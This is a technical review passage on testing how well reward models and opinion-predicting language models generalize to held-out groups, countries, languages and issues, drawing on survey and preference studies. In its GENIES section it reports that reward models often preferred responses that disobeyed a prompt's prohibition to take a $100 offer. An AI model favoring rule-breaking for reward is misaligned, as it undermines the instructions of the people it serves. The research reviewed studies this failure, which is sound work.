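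A swap control can measure how much of a model's improvement depends on having the correct label, as it could for *LoRe*. The researcher gives the trained model the wrong person, group or country label and checks whether its predictions get worse. Suppose a model's distance from a group's real answers falls from 0.17 to 0.10 with training. If the distance is 0.11 with another group's label, then 0.06 of the 0.07 improvement doesn't depend on the correct label.

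Suh and colleagues ran a version of this test on pairs of groups, measuring the distance between one group's real answers and the model's predictions under another group's label. If the model uses labels properly, this distance should be small for similar groups and large for dissimilar ones. Among the survey's respondents, the closer two groups were in education, the more similar their answers were. The trained model's predictions followed this pattern across six levels of education, even though only two of them were in the training data. The untrained model's predictions did not. The results were similar for age, party and ideology.

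SubPOP's model therefore adjusts its predictions to the group, including groups absent from training. But the 44.7% for age groups reflects both this adjustment and what the model learned about survey answers in general, and the pattern alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) measured the two effects separately. Researchers had language models predict each survey respondent's answers, giving them either that respondent's profile or a different respondent's. When the models had no other information about the person, both kinds of profile improved estimates for the whole population by 8 to 10 percentage points. But only the right profiles helped in comparing groups, reproducing 40% of the group differences found in a Pew survey, compared with about 1% for the wrong profiles. When the researchers grouped the wrong-profile predictions by the profile in the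 prompt instead of the respondent's real characteristics, 36% of the differences reappeared, so the models were following the profile they were given.

A swap control can also detect an effect that is too small to be useful. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) had a model predict participants' responses from detailed personal profiles, then randomly reassigned the predictions among participants 10,000 times. The original pairing matched participants better than every reassignment did, so the profiles clearly carried some information about individuals. Yet the paper concludes overall that richer profiles fail to make models faithful to individuals.

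Language models can also give different answers when run twice on the same input, so part of the change after a swap may be noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) accounts for this by changing one field of a profile at a time, such as gender, and comparing the resulting shift with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged profile.

### Why the results differ

*Beyond Demographics* and SubPOP measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether models can learn from demographic descriptions. SubPOP's model predicts how a group's answers divide, while the model in *Beyond Demographics* predicts one person's rating. In the example where 70% of younger people and 55% of older people support legal cannabis, a model that ignores age would predict 62.5% for both groups and be off by 7.5 points each time. A model that uses age could predict both percentages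 exactly, but it would predict individuals no better, because most people in both groups support legal cannabis. Learning about age differences could therefore improve a model's results in SubPOP without improving them in a test on individuals.

Averaging over several hundred people also largely cancels out the idiosyncratic and unstable opinions that Lauderdale and colleagues measured, which are much of what makes individuals hard to predict.

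How much demographics help probably also depends on the subject. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested predictions about individuals, using a score on which guessing gives about 50. Adding demographics raised the score from 50.1 to 57.5 on political beliefs and from 50.0 to 63.1 on religious ones. In a much smaller category of humorous statements, the score went from 51.4 to 50.7. Demographics can therefore help predict individuals' views on subjects where groups hold clearly different positions. Judging whether an email is polite may depend more on personal taste.

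The descriptions also differed. SubPOP's training groups included parties, ideologies and religions, which relate directly to many of the survey's questions, while *Beyond Demographics* used only age, gender, race and education. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because SubPOP's model also adjusted to age and education.

Suh and colleagues do not establish why their model generalizes to unseen groups. One plausible reason is that the text used to pretrain language models contains a great deal about older people, Catholics and conservatives, and training on surveys teaches the models to apply that information as well as patterns in the training answers.

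The evidence for reward models is less encouraging. Yang added demographic descriptions to the prompts of already trained reward models and found that this barely changed how well their scores matched the described group's opinions. Developers therefore can't adapt an ordinary reward model to a new group just by naming the group. These models had not been trained to use such descriptions, however, so a reward model might still be able to learn to use them.

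### A group that differs on one issue

Good average results on a held-out group can hide a serious failure. Suppose a dataset covers ten issues, with the same number of preference pairs on each, and on every issue 80% of people prefer one side. One religious minority has the same split on nine issues, but on euthanasia only 20% of its members prefer the side that most other people do.

A model trained on everyone except this group learns the general majority's position on each issue. On this group, its predictions are correct 80% of the time on nine issues and 20% of the time on euthanasia, for an average of 74%. Because that average is only 6 points below the best possible score of 80%, it hides how badly the model does on euthanasia.

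Averaging hides the same problem in survey predictions. The model's estimate of the group's support is exact on nine issues and 60 points off on the tenth, so the average error is only 6 points. An average over all of OpinionQA's questions could hide many such exceptions.

A few answers from a member of the group may not help either. If they concern drug policy or taxation, they look like anyone else's, and a method such as *LoRe* or *PAL* will place the person with the majority. Predicting the person's view on euthanasia requires an answer about euthanasia or about an issue that depends on the same value, such as abortion.

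A swap control wouldn't reveal the failure. If the model has learned no difference between this group and the others, its predictions stay the same when the researcher changes the label. That is correct on nine issues but wrong on the one where the group differs. The researcher could easily conclude that the label carries no information on any issue.

Including the group in training doesn't solve the problem if the reward model gets no group labels. If the group makes up 5% of annotators, overall support for the majority's position on euthanasia falls only from 80% to 77%, and the model still predicts that position for everyone. A model that receives group labels could learn the exception from the group's own choices. When the group is absent from training, the preference data don't show the exception, and the model can predict the group's position correctly only if it has already learned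 it from other text.

Researchers can easily find this failure by reporting results for each issue separately. Out of 20 of the group's choices on euthanasia, a model that had learned the group's preferences would predict about 16 correctly, while this one would predict about four.

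## Held-out countries and languages

A regional split holds out every annotator from a country or a larger region such as Africa. Its results are harder to interpret than those of a demographic split, because people in another country may differ in their values, their language and the topics they raise, all at once. Language models' pretraining data also covers some countries far more than others. A reward model could lose accuracy in a new country for any of these reasons.

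### What changes with a country

Even countries in the same part of the world differ in their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A random subset of one country's participants matched that country's full sample better than participants from another country did, even when the subset was smaller. But demographic groups within a country differed almost as much (0.306 on average) as the countries did (0.354 on the same scale).

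The participants also picked the situations they thought revealed their culture's values. Family, education, work and personal life choices were popular in all four countries, but Singaporeans picked religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average. If a reward model were tested on Singapore, the test data would therefore contain a slightly different mix of issues from the training data. Researchers can allow for this by comparing countries on the same issue.

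Comparing countries that share a language makes it easier to separate the effects of language and population. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares AI responses with survey answers in Arabic from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, in English from Britain, Kenya and the United States, and in Spanish from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. It only prompts existing models, but the same country groups could be used to split training and test data by region. For example, a reward model trained on British and American choices could be tested on Kenyan choices in English to see whether it generalizes to a new population when the language stays the same.

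Familiarity from pretraining is the hardest of these to control. A country can be absent from the preference data and still appear in millions of the documents that the underlying language model was trained on. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how well the open-ended answers of three language models fitted local norms in 75 countries. When the prompt didn't name a country, the answers suited Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than the rest by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 points, mainly by improving the answers for the other countries, so the models had learned more about those countries than their default answers showed. If researchers withheld New Zealand from the preference data, a reward model built on one of these language models might still do well there because the language model's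 default answers already suit New Zealanders.

### Neighbors in the training data

Withholding one country is a weak test if similar countries stay in training. Suppose 70% of Australians and 68% of New Zealanders support legal euthanasia. A model trained without New Zealand's answers can copy Australia's and be off by only 2 points. If the researcher withholds a whole continent, copying the most similar country left in training may give an error of 20 or 30 points. To do better, the model needs information about the withheld countries themselves or about what makes countries differ.

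Data from neighboring countries doesn't always help, though. *Predicting Survey Response with Quotation-based Modeling* (2023) predicted how favorably people in various countries viewed the United States. It measured error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. When the researchers left out one country at a time, the median error was 0.19, compared with 0.04 when the training data included that country. For Hungary in 2018, the error was 0.32 without Hungarian data and 0.01 with it. A country's view of the United States may depend heavily on its own politics, which other countries' answers don't reflect.

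### The World Values Survey experiment

The most informative test on new countries so far comes from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, who trained seven language models on the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. Each prompt asks how someone from a given country would answer a question. As with SubPOP, training adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer options to match people's real answers.

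The researchers used 46 countries for training and withheld two sets: eight African countries, and eleven countries with medium GDP from several continents. The paper counts 65 countries in total, but Nigeria and Morocco are in both withheld sets, so there are 63 different countries, 17 of them withheld. The researchers also split the questions by topic, with 150 on subjects such as social trust, corruption and migration for training, 35 on religion and ethics for validation, and about 60 on politics for testing.

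The table gives results for one of the models, Llama3-8B-Instruct. The scores are one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. As a swap control, the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one from the survey, which gives the "wrong country" columns. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the improvement from training that remains when the prompt names the wrong country.

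| Test | Before training | Before, wrong country | After training | After, wrong country | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.574 | 0.777 | 0.756 | 89% |
| African countries, known questions | 0.650 | 0.626 | 0.881 | 0.826 | 76% |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.563 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 84% |
| Medium-GDP countries, known questions | 0.657 | 0.644 | 0.890 | 0.833 | 76% |
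| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.587 | 0.784 | 0.764 | 90% |

Training helped in every test, including the two where both the country and the question were new. On new questions, the model did no better on the 46 countries it had trained on than on the withheld ones. The countries in each set differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that leaving a country out of training reduced performance there only a little. Results were similar on a second survey, by the Pew Research Center, where the trained model scored 0.767 on ten of the training countries and 0.755 on the withheld medium-GDP countries.

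This model lost much more accuracy on new questions than on new countries. All four Llama models show this gap, but on this measure the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly don't.

The African countries were slightly harder than the medium-GDP ones on known questions, at 0.881 against 0.890. The other six models differ in the same direction, by between 0.009 and 0.052. This is expected, since most of the medium-GDP countries have close neighbors in training, such as Slovakia for Czechia, Cyprus for Greece, and Australia for New Zealand.

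However, the African set is less isolated than it sounds, because Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia are Arab states, as are Jordan, Iraq and Lebanon in the training set. Only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are from a region with no training countries. Surprisingly, these four weren't clearly harder to predict. Cao and colleagues measured how often the models' most likely option was the country's most popular answer. On known questions, this accuracy was highest for Ethiopia and Nigeria, at close to 80%. On new questions, it fell especially far for Egypt and Tunisia.

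A model can accurately predict a country's most popular answers but fail to capture how its people differ. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained language models to predict individuals' answers to the same survey from short descriptions of their background and outlook. All 12 countries in the study, including Nigeria, were in the training data. On new questions, the most accurate model predicted nearly the same answer for every Nigerian, regardless of the description. Its predictions had only 11% of the spread of Nigerians' real answers, compared with 70% to 87% for Western countries.

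### How much depends on the right country?

On known questions, training raised the score for African countries from 0.650 to 0.881. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained model still reached 0.826. The share of the gain that remains is

$$\frac{0.826 - 0.650}{0.881 - 0.650} = \frac{0.176}{0.231} \approx 76\%$$

About three quarters of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on knowing which country the question is about. The model had seen answers to the same questions from 46 other countries, so it could learn how people in general answer them and apply that to every country. A model that does this is much like the majority-view model in the earlier example, except that it uses the world's typical answers instead of a majority position.

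The remaining quarter of the gain, 0.055, depends on the right country. No African country was in the training data, so the model must have used what it had already learned about these countries or patterns it had learned from others. Real generalization to new countries therefore accounts for much less than the full rise from 0.650 to 0.881.

Measured by Wasserstein distance, 78% of the gain remains for both withheld sets on known questions, and 93% to 96% remains on new questions. The country's name therefore contributes least on new questions, where the model has no answers from other countries to adjust.

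The share also depends on how badly the model did before training. Llama3-8B-Instruct started from a low score, and some of its improvement probably came from learning to spread its probabilities across the options. The base version, which has no chat training, started at 0.768 for African countries on known questions, and 61% of its gain remained with the wrong country label. Across all seven models, the share ranges from 57% to 88%. Llama3-8B-Instruct has one of the higher shares, yet it lost more points from the wrong label than any other model. A study should therefore report the loss in points as well as the share.

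Giving the models the wrong country lowers the score by an average of 0.026 after training and 0.005 before it, across the seven models and five tests. Training made the models about five times as sensitive to the country, but their sensitivity was very low to begin with. The paper's text gives average drops of 16.7% and 3.7%, but these are close to the totals across the seven models, so they overstate the effect. Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did, with or without training.

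Using a random wrong country is a mild form of the swap control. Replacing Tunisia with Jordan removes less information than replacing it with Japan, because the likely answers in Tunisia and Jordan are more similar. Some questions also get similar answers everywhere, so no swap could make much difference on them. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (2026) predicts a person's missing survey answers from ten of their other answers. To avoid such questions, it uses only seven, selected in advance because adding the person's country clearly improved predictions for them in a separate part of the data. A swap on these questions is more informative because the correct label is known to help.

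The average of the training countries' real answers to each question would be a better reference point than the untrained model. Cao and colleagues report such a baseline, but its score for African countries is only 0.509, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.826 for a wrong country. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from an average of several distributions is never larger than the average of the divergences from each one, so if the trained model has learned the training countries' answers, averaging them should do at least about as well as naming a country at random. The two figures are therefore probably not comparable, and it is unclear by how much the trained model beats a simple average.

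### Reward models for countries already in training

Studies of reward models and culture have mostly tested new people or new questions from countries that were in the training data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to build separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It trained each model on 85% of the country's participants and tested it on the other 15%, so no model was tested on a country missing from its training data.

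The smaller of the two ready-made starting reward models averaged 58.6% pair accuracy across the seven countries. Fine-tuning it on each country's choices raised this to 62.1%, and the paper's method, which gives less weight to choices that conflict strongly with the starting model's scores, reached 63.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy for Mexico from 51.6% to 60.9% but lowered it for South Africa from 64.1% to 61.8%.

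The average gain of 3.6 points from ordinary fine-tuning could come from learning about the country or from getting used to PRISM's prompts and chatbots. Testing the Chilean model on Mexican participants would help distinguish the two. If it did as well on them as the Mexican model does, little of the Mexican model's gain would come from learning about Mexico.

Oh and colleagues also tried training only on choices that the starting model predicted wrongly, on the theory that these show what is distinctive about a country. The resulting models scored 63.0% on similar choices in the test set, but 46.9% on the whole test set, which is worse than guessing. A model could produce this pattern by partly reversing the starting model's rankings, without learning anything about the country. The drop also suggests that much of what predicts people's choices in these countries also predicts choices elsewhere.

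Two other projects started from cultural norms or surveys and used AI to produce the preference pairs. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on situations from 19 cultures, with an AI system scoring which responses were culturally appropriate. It also tested the model on an outside benchmark, but kept only the items about those 19 cultures, so the test can't show whether the training would help with cultures outside the training data. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the benchmark score was 60.2, compared with 56.9 for picking at random. All seven general-purpose reward models did worse than random picking, so training on these cultures helped with new questions about them.

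*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs, all in English. It then trained one language model for each of five countries directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Training brought the models closer to their countries' profiles in an independent study of cultural differences, reducing the error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. But the five models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Some of India's improvement might therefore remain if the model trained on Japanese answers replaced the Indian model, which is what the swap control tests for surveys.

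### Translated preference data

A reward model may also have to work in a language for which nobody has collected preference data. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL for this situation. It uses English preference pairs and unlabeled text in the new language, and trains two parts of the model against each other:

1. A critic tries to tell the two languages apart from the model's internal representations of prompts and responses.
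2. The language model adjusts its representations to make them harder to tell apart.
3. Meanwhile, a scoring layer learns from the English choices. If the representations no longer depend on the language, the scores should carry over.

To test DIAL, the researchers took Reddit users' preferences between answers on three English-language forums and machine-translated the text into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A reward model trained only on the English pairs averaged 62% accuracy on the translated pairs. DIAL reached 66%, about the same as a model trained directly on translated pairs.

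This is good evidence that a reward model can carry preferences across languages. But the people whose preferences it predicts are the same kind of Reddit users throughout, because translating a response doesn't change who chose it. The theory behind the method makes the same assumption. Wu and Choudhury prove that

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{English}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W$$

Here each $\epsilon$ is the model's error in one language, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two languages' data, and $K$ limits how quickly the scores can change. Both errors are measured against the same true preference function. If Koreans prefer different responses from English-speaking Reddit users, the bound needs another term for that disagreement, and making the languages indistinguishable can't reduce that term.

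Suppose Korean readers would reverse 20% of the Reddit users' choices, and these reversals are independent of the model's mistakes. A model that scores 66% on the translated test set would then predict the Korean readers' own choices correctly only about 60% of the time (0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2).

Cao and colleagues came closer to changing only the language when they trained and tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on a Chinese version of the survey questions, with the same countries' answers as targets. The model's score for African countries on known questions was 0.852, compared with 0.881 in English. This drop was smaller than the one from naming the wrong country.

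*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from native speakers instead of translating them. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated responses in their own languages to questions about culture, such as social norms and proverbs. After the language model Gemma2-9B was trained on these preferences, its average score out of 10 rose from 6.5 to 6.9 in Chinese, from 5.3 to 5.8 in Arabic and from 5.1 to 5.3 in Japanese. The test used 150 new questions for each of the same three cultures. Additional annotators agreed closely with the original ones, which suggests that most of the questions have answers that people in the culture accept. *CARE* is therefore mainly a test of cultural knowledge. A few annotators are enough for that, but they couldn't represent a country's range of views on a contested issue.

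Benchmarks for finished reward models raise a similar problem. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test covering ten cultures, each in its own language. For each prompt, AI systems wrote one response using correct information about the culture and three using information that didn't match it. The reward model must pick the correct response, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 76.5%, and questions about values were the hardest. The correct answer comes from reference material rather than a person's choice, and the study didn't control what the reward models had trained on. The results therefore show which models know more about a culture, but not whether they generalize to people who were absent from their training data.

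The same researchers checked whether reward models respond to cultural content or to surface features by altering responses about Arab, Chinese and Spanish culture. For the best models, changing the cultural content moved the scores most. The weaker models' scores moved more when the name of the culture was removed, or when the response was reworded or put into another language. A weaker model could therefore appear to fail on a new country when it has only failed on a new language.

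Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared their benchmark with M-RewardBench, a translation of an English test set. They used 17 reward models to train language models, then measured how well the resulting models handled cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on the new benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in performance on those tasks, while their scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. A reward model that does well on a translated test set may be of little use for cultural questions.

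### Withholding whole countries from preference data

No published study seems to have trained a reward model on people's choices in some countries and tested it on choices from countries absent from the training data. Cao and colleagues withheld whole countries, but they trained on survey answers rather than preference pairs.

PRISM has enough data for a first attempt. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 600 of PRISM's 1,500 participants come from the UK and US samples, and the other 900 from 33 country-specific studies. Those studies average about 27 people each, so a result for one country would be imprecise, but a researcher could withhold a whole region. Nearly all the conversations are in English, so the language would stay the same while the population changed.

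A reward model could score quite well on such a test by recognizing helpful and accurate answers, even if it had learned nothing about what people in the withheld country value. Yao and colleagues studied the comments in which participants explained their preferences in PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who created Community Alignment, tried four training methods on PRISM's prompts and responses. All four struggled to learn broad value orientations, such as traditional or secular ones, because the responses were too alike.

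## Held-out issues

A split by issue holds out everyone's choices on an issue such as euthanasia. This can be harder than holding out a country, as it was for most of Cao and colleagues' survey models, because the model has nobody's answers on the issue to learn from. The test gets easier the more closely the issues in the training data are related to the held-out one.

### How new is a new issue?

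Papers call questions "unseen" in tests that differ greatly in difficulty. The table lists six kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is absent from training | What training may still contain |
|---|---|
| One wording of a question about euthanasia | The same question in other words |
| One question about euthanasia | Other questions about euthanasia |
| Every question on the topic of euthanasia | Questions about abortion or suicide |
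| A survey module on ethics that covers all three | Questions about religion and politics |
| A whole survey that asks about euthanasia | Other surveys, some of which may ask about it too |
| An issue that arose after the language model's pretraining | Older issues that resemble it |

Even rewording a question can change the right answer. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, has asked both whether homosexual couples have the right to marry and whether they "should" have it. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) found that their model predicted slightly less agreement with the "should" version.

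New answer options can affect a model's accuracy more than new wording. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the same World Values Survey questions into statements at two levels of detail. The coarse version groups answers on the same side, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", while the fine version separates them. A model trained to predict coarse answers got 73.6% of them right but only 44.1% of the fine ones, compared with 59.9% for a model trained on fine answers.

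A different survey isn't always a stricter test than a withheld module, because two surveys often cover the same controversies. SubPOP's test on the General Social Survey, for example, changed the institution and the wording more than the subjects. The difficulty of the new questions also matters. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports the errors of a small specialized model as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make the predicted distribution match the real one. Its error was 0.045 on withheld questions from survey families in its training data and 0.047 on new questions. These similar errors suggest that the model lost almost no accuracy on new questions, but those questions were probably easier. The general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5, prompted with a few examples, had an error of 0.033 on them, compared with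 0.061 on opinion surveys from the training families. The specialized model tied with Opus 5.5 on the familiar surveys but did worse than it on the new questions.

The strictest test uses an issue that is absent from the language model's training text. For a model whose pretraining text ended in 2019, one such issue is whether employers may require vaccination against COVID-19.

### Questions the survey never asked

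Kim and Lee compared three kinds of missing data in the General Social Survey. Their data cover 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021, with every answer reduced to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree. The model works as follows:

1. A language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the text of the question into a list of numbers. Kim and Lee left this model unchanged and trained a small layer that shortens the list to 50 numbers.
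2. Each respondent has a list of 50 numbers, and so does each survey year. Both start out random, and training adjusts them to fit the answers.
3. A further network combines the three lists into a probability that this respondent agrees with this question in this year.

The researchers then withheld single answers, everyone's answers to a question in one year, or everyone's answers to a question in all years. In each case, they withheld about 10% of the data at a time.

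| Withheld at random | AUC for individuals | Correlation for public opinion | Public opinion predicted within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| A question in one year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| A question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC resembles pair accuracy, but the two answers can come from different people and concern different questions.

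A model can get a high AUC without distinguishing between people. Suppose 90% of people answer "agree" to one question and 10% to another, and the model gives everyone the same high score on the first and the same low score on the second. If we pick one "agree" and one "disagree" at random, there is a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance that the "agree" comes from the first question and the "disagree" from the second. The model ranks these pairs correctly. In another 18% of pairs, both answers come from the same question, so their scores tie and count as half correct. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90.

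One of Kim and Lee's checks works as a swap control for this. In the test on missing years, they shuffled the respondents' lists of numbers so that the model used the wrong person's list. AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, so 62% of the model's advantage over guessing (0.220 of 0.357) didn't depend on who was answering. On questions absent from every year, the model scored 0.701 with the right person's list, slightly below the 0.720 it scored on familiar questions with the wrong one.

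The drop is even clearer for public opinion. With a correlation of 0.68, the predictions account for about 46% of the variation in how many people agree with each question. Fewer than one prediction in five was within 5 percentage points of the real figure, and about one in three was within 10.

When a question is missing from every year, the model can relate it to the questions it was trained on only through its text, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of language model. AUC on these questions was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large (a much smaller model), 0.661 with GPT-J-6B and 0.701 with Alpaca-7B. For single missing answers, a method that ignored the text scored 0.856, almost as high as the full model.

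Even 0.701 is probably too high an estimate for a new issue, because Kim and Lee chose the withheld questions at random. Each related question had a 90% chance of staying in the training data. The question about same-sex marriage correlates at 0.645 and 0.628 with two other questions about homosexuality, and when it is withheld, the chance that both of the others are withheld too is about 1%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their test covers only questions related to others in the survey and can't show how the model would do on a subject the survey has never covered, such as K-pop.

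Kim and Lee also tested the model with whole modules of related questions removed. Its predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.937 with real public opinion and 72.8% within 5 points. But the questions were removed only for some years, so the model could still learn from answers to them in other years. In another check, removing the 50 questions most closely correlated with the one on same-sex marriage barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee infer that the model relies on broad patterns of belief. The result does suggest that the model can estimate a respondent's views from less closely related answers, but here too it had already learned from other years how people with different views answer the question.

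Predicting answers for missing years is much easier than predicting answers on unseen issues. Other pollsters sometimes asked the same questions in years when the General Social Survey did not. The model's predictions for those years correlated with the pollsters' results at 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the survey's own results.

Training on the survey also lost its advantage on questions absent from every year. Kim and Lee compared their model with GPT-4o on answers from 2018, giving GPT-4o each respondent's demographics and their answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target. Their model was right 78.7% of the time on single missing answers and 67.2% on questions it had never seen, while GPT-4o was right 70.3% of the time on both. This comparison favors GPT-4o, because finding the ten most correlated questions requires existing answers to the target question.

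### Reading a stance and inferring one

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, seems to contradict these results. It describes a system that writes statements that a group of people with different opinions might all accept. The study reports no apparent loss of performance on whole topics withheld from training.

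A language model generated questions about British politics, such as whether to renationalize the railways, and the researchers kept 2,922 of them. They grouped these by similarity of wording into 110 topics (125 according to the appendix) and held out several topics containing 302 questions. Participants in groups of four or five each wrote a short opinion on a question. The language model then drafted 16 statements, a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one, and the system picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Participants rated that statement on a seven-point scale.

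Participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on withheld topics. When the researchers compared average ratings instead of the best ones, the figures were 78% and 76%. The system also beat simpler versions of itself by similar margins on both sets of topics.

These figures measure the whole system, including the language model that wrote the statements. Comparing the full system with a version that drafts a single statement and uses it without selection isolates the reward model's contribution. In a statistical model of the ratings, the estimated benefit of selection was 0.12 (standard error 0.05) on familiar topics and 0.26 (standard error 0.07) on withheld ones. The reward model was therefore at least as useful on topics absent from its training as on familiar ones.

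The withheld topics were less divisive, which may have made agreement easier. At least one person took the other side in 37.1% of discussions on withheld topics and 50.6% on familiar ones. Some of this difference may come from group size, since one evaluation used groups of five for familiar topics and four for withheld ones.

Bakker and colleagues' result is compatible with Kim and Lee's because Bakker's reward model received each participant's written opinion on the question under discussion. Suppose Ana writes that terminally ill people should be free to decide when to die. To predict whether she will agree with a statement supporting legal euthanasia with medical safeguards, the model has to interpret her opinion and compare it with the statement. Kim and Lee's model would have had to predict her view on euthanasia from her views on other issues, such as drug policy, without anyone's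 answers to the euthanasia question.

The ability to understand a written opinion applies to any topic, so there is little reason for it to fail on a new one. It also takes more than matching words, since the reward model predicted participants' choices better than several measures of the overlap in wording between an opinion and a statement.

Bakker and colleagues emptied the grid's column for training but filled in Ana's cell at test time. With a small change, they could test inference by giving the reward model Ana's opinion on drug policy and having it predict how she would rate statements about euthanasia.

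### From Python code to US history

Reward models can succeed on material that looks nothing like their training data, often for unclear reasons. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests of how reward models generalize, each of which trains a model on one set of preference pairs and scores it on another. Most of the pairs have an agreed right answer, so the tests cover new tasks rather than issues people disagree on, but the method would also work for contested issues.

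Some of the tests, which the researchers call extreme, make the new material as different as possible from the training material. After training only on answers to Python programming problems, a reward model based on the 30-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. This result could mean that the model learned what makes an answer good in general.

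The other tests check for particular mistakes. In one, the preferred responses are shorter in the training data and longer in the test data, so a model that had learned to prefer short responses would fail. In another, the prompt forbids something but offers $100 for doing it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed and took the reward. They also favored answers that repeated common human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instructions called for inaccurate ones.

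The same models did well on the extreme tests and badly on the probes. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned features that usually accompany good responses, rather than how to judge whether a response follows instructions. These features were also present in the US history questions. Larger models did better on the extreme tests but no better on the probes.

Accuracy on familiar data also poorly predicted which training method would generalize best. The researchers combined 15 of the hardest tests into a benchmark. When the model was trained and tested on the same kind of data, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy, while a method that looks for a "good response" direction in the model's internal representations reached 86%. The second method generalized better across the benchmark, but it was still near or below chance on six of the 15 tests.

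Similar probes appear in later studies, including *UNMASK* and Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiments with altered responses about culture. For a held-out issue such as euthanasia, a comparable probe would use pairs in which the response that respects liberty is longer, less polite or less typical of a chatbot.

### Predicting the rest of a person's answers

A person's answers on some issues can help predict their answers on others, as in the cell for Ana on euthanasia. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 253 questions from the World Values Survey. For each of 800 people, they gave a language model up to 200 of the person's answers and had it predict 39 others across 13 subjects. The figures below are for coarse answers.

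| Prediction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among other respondents | 65.0% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model, with 200 answers | 74.7% |

The 200 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.7 points, but it still did slightly worse than always predicting the most common answer, regardless of the person. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the comparison is more useful for showing the value of a good baseline than for judging what language models can do now.

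The trained model's 74.7% accuracy is clearly better than predicting the most common answer would give. But its training data included other people's answers to all 253 questions, so this tests the model on new people, with few-shot adaptation, and not on new questions. A simple lookup was almost as accurate, at 73.7%. For each person, Jiang and colleagues found the training respondents whose known answers best matched that person's, then predicted the most common answer among them.

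How much a person's other answers help prediction depends on the subject. With 200 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 72.8% on religious questions but went from 58.3% to 58.0% on economic ones. But 200 answers cover nearly all the questions outside the test, so they would usually include most of the person's other answers about religion, and an answer that God is very important in their life already indicates much of what they will say about prayer.

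*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removed these closely related questions by withholding a whole subject at a time. It used the same survey, with 480 people from 12 countries. A language model turned each person's answers into a written profile with a section on each subject, then answered the survey as that person in response to a second prompt. With the full profile, the model got 90.8% of answers right, but this shows only that the profile preserved what the person had said. When the researchers removed the section on a subject and tested the model on that subject, accuracy averaged 57.4%.

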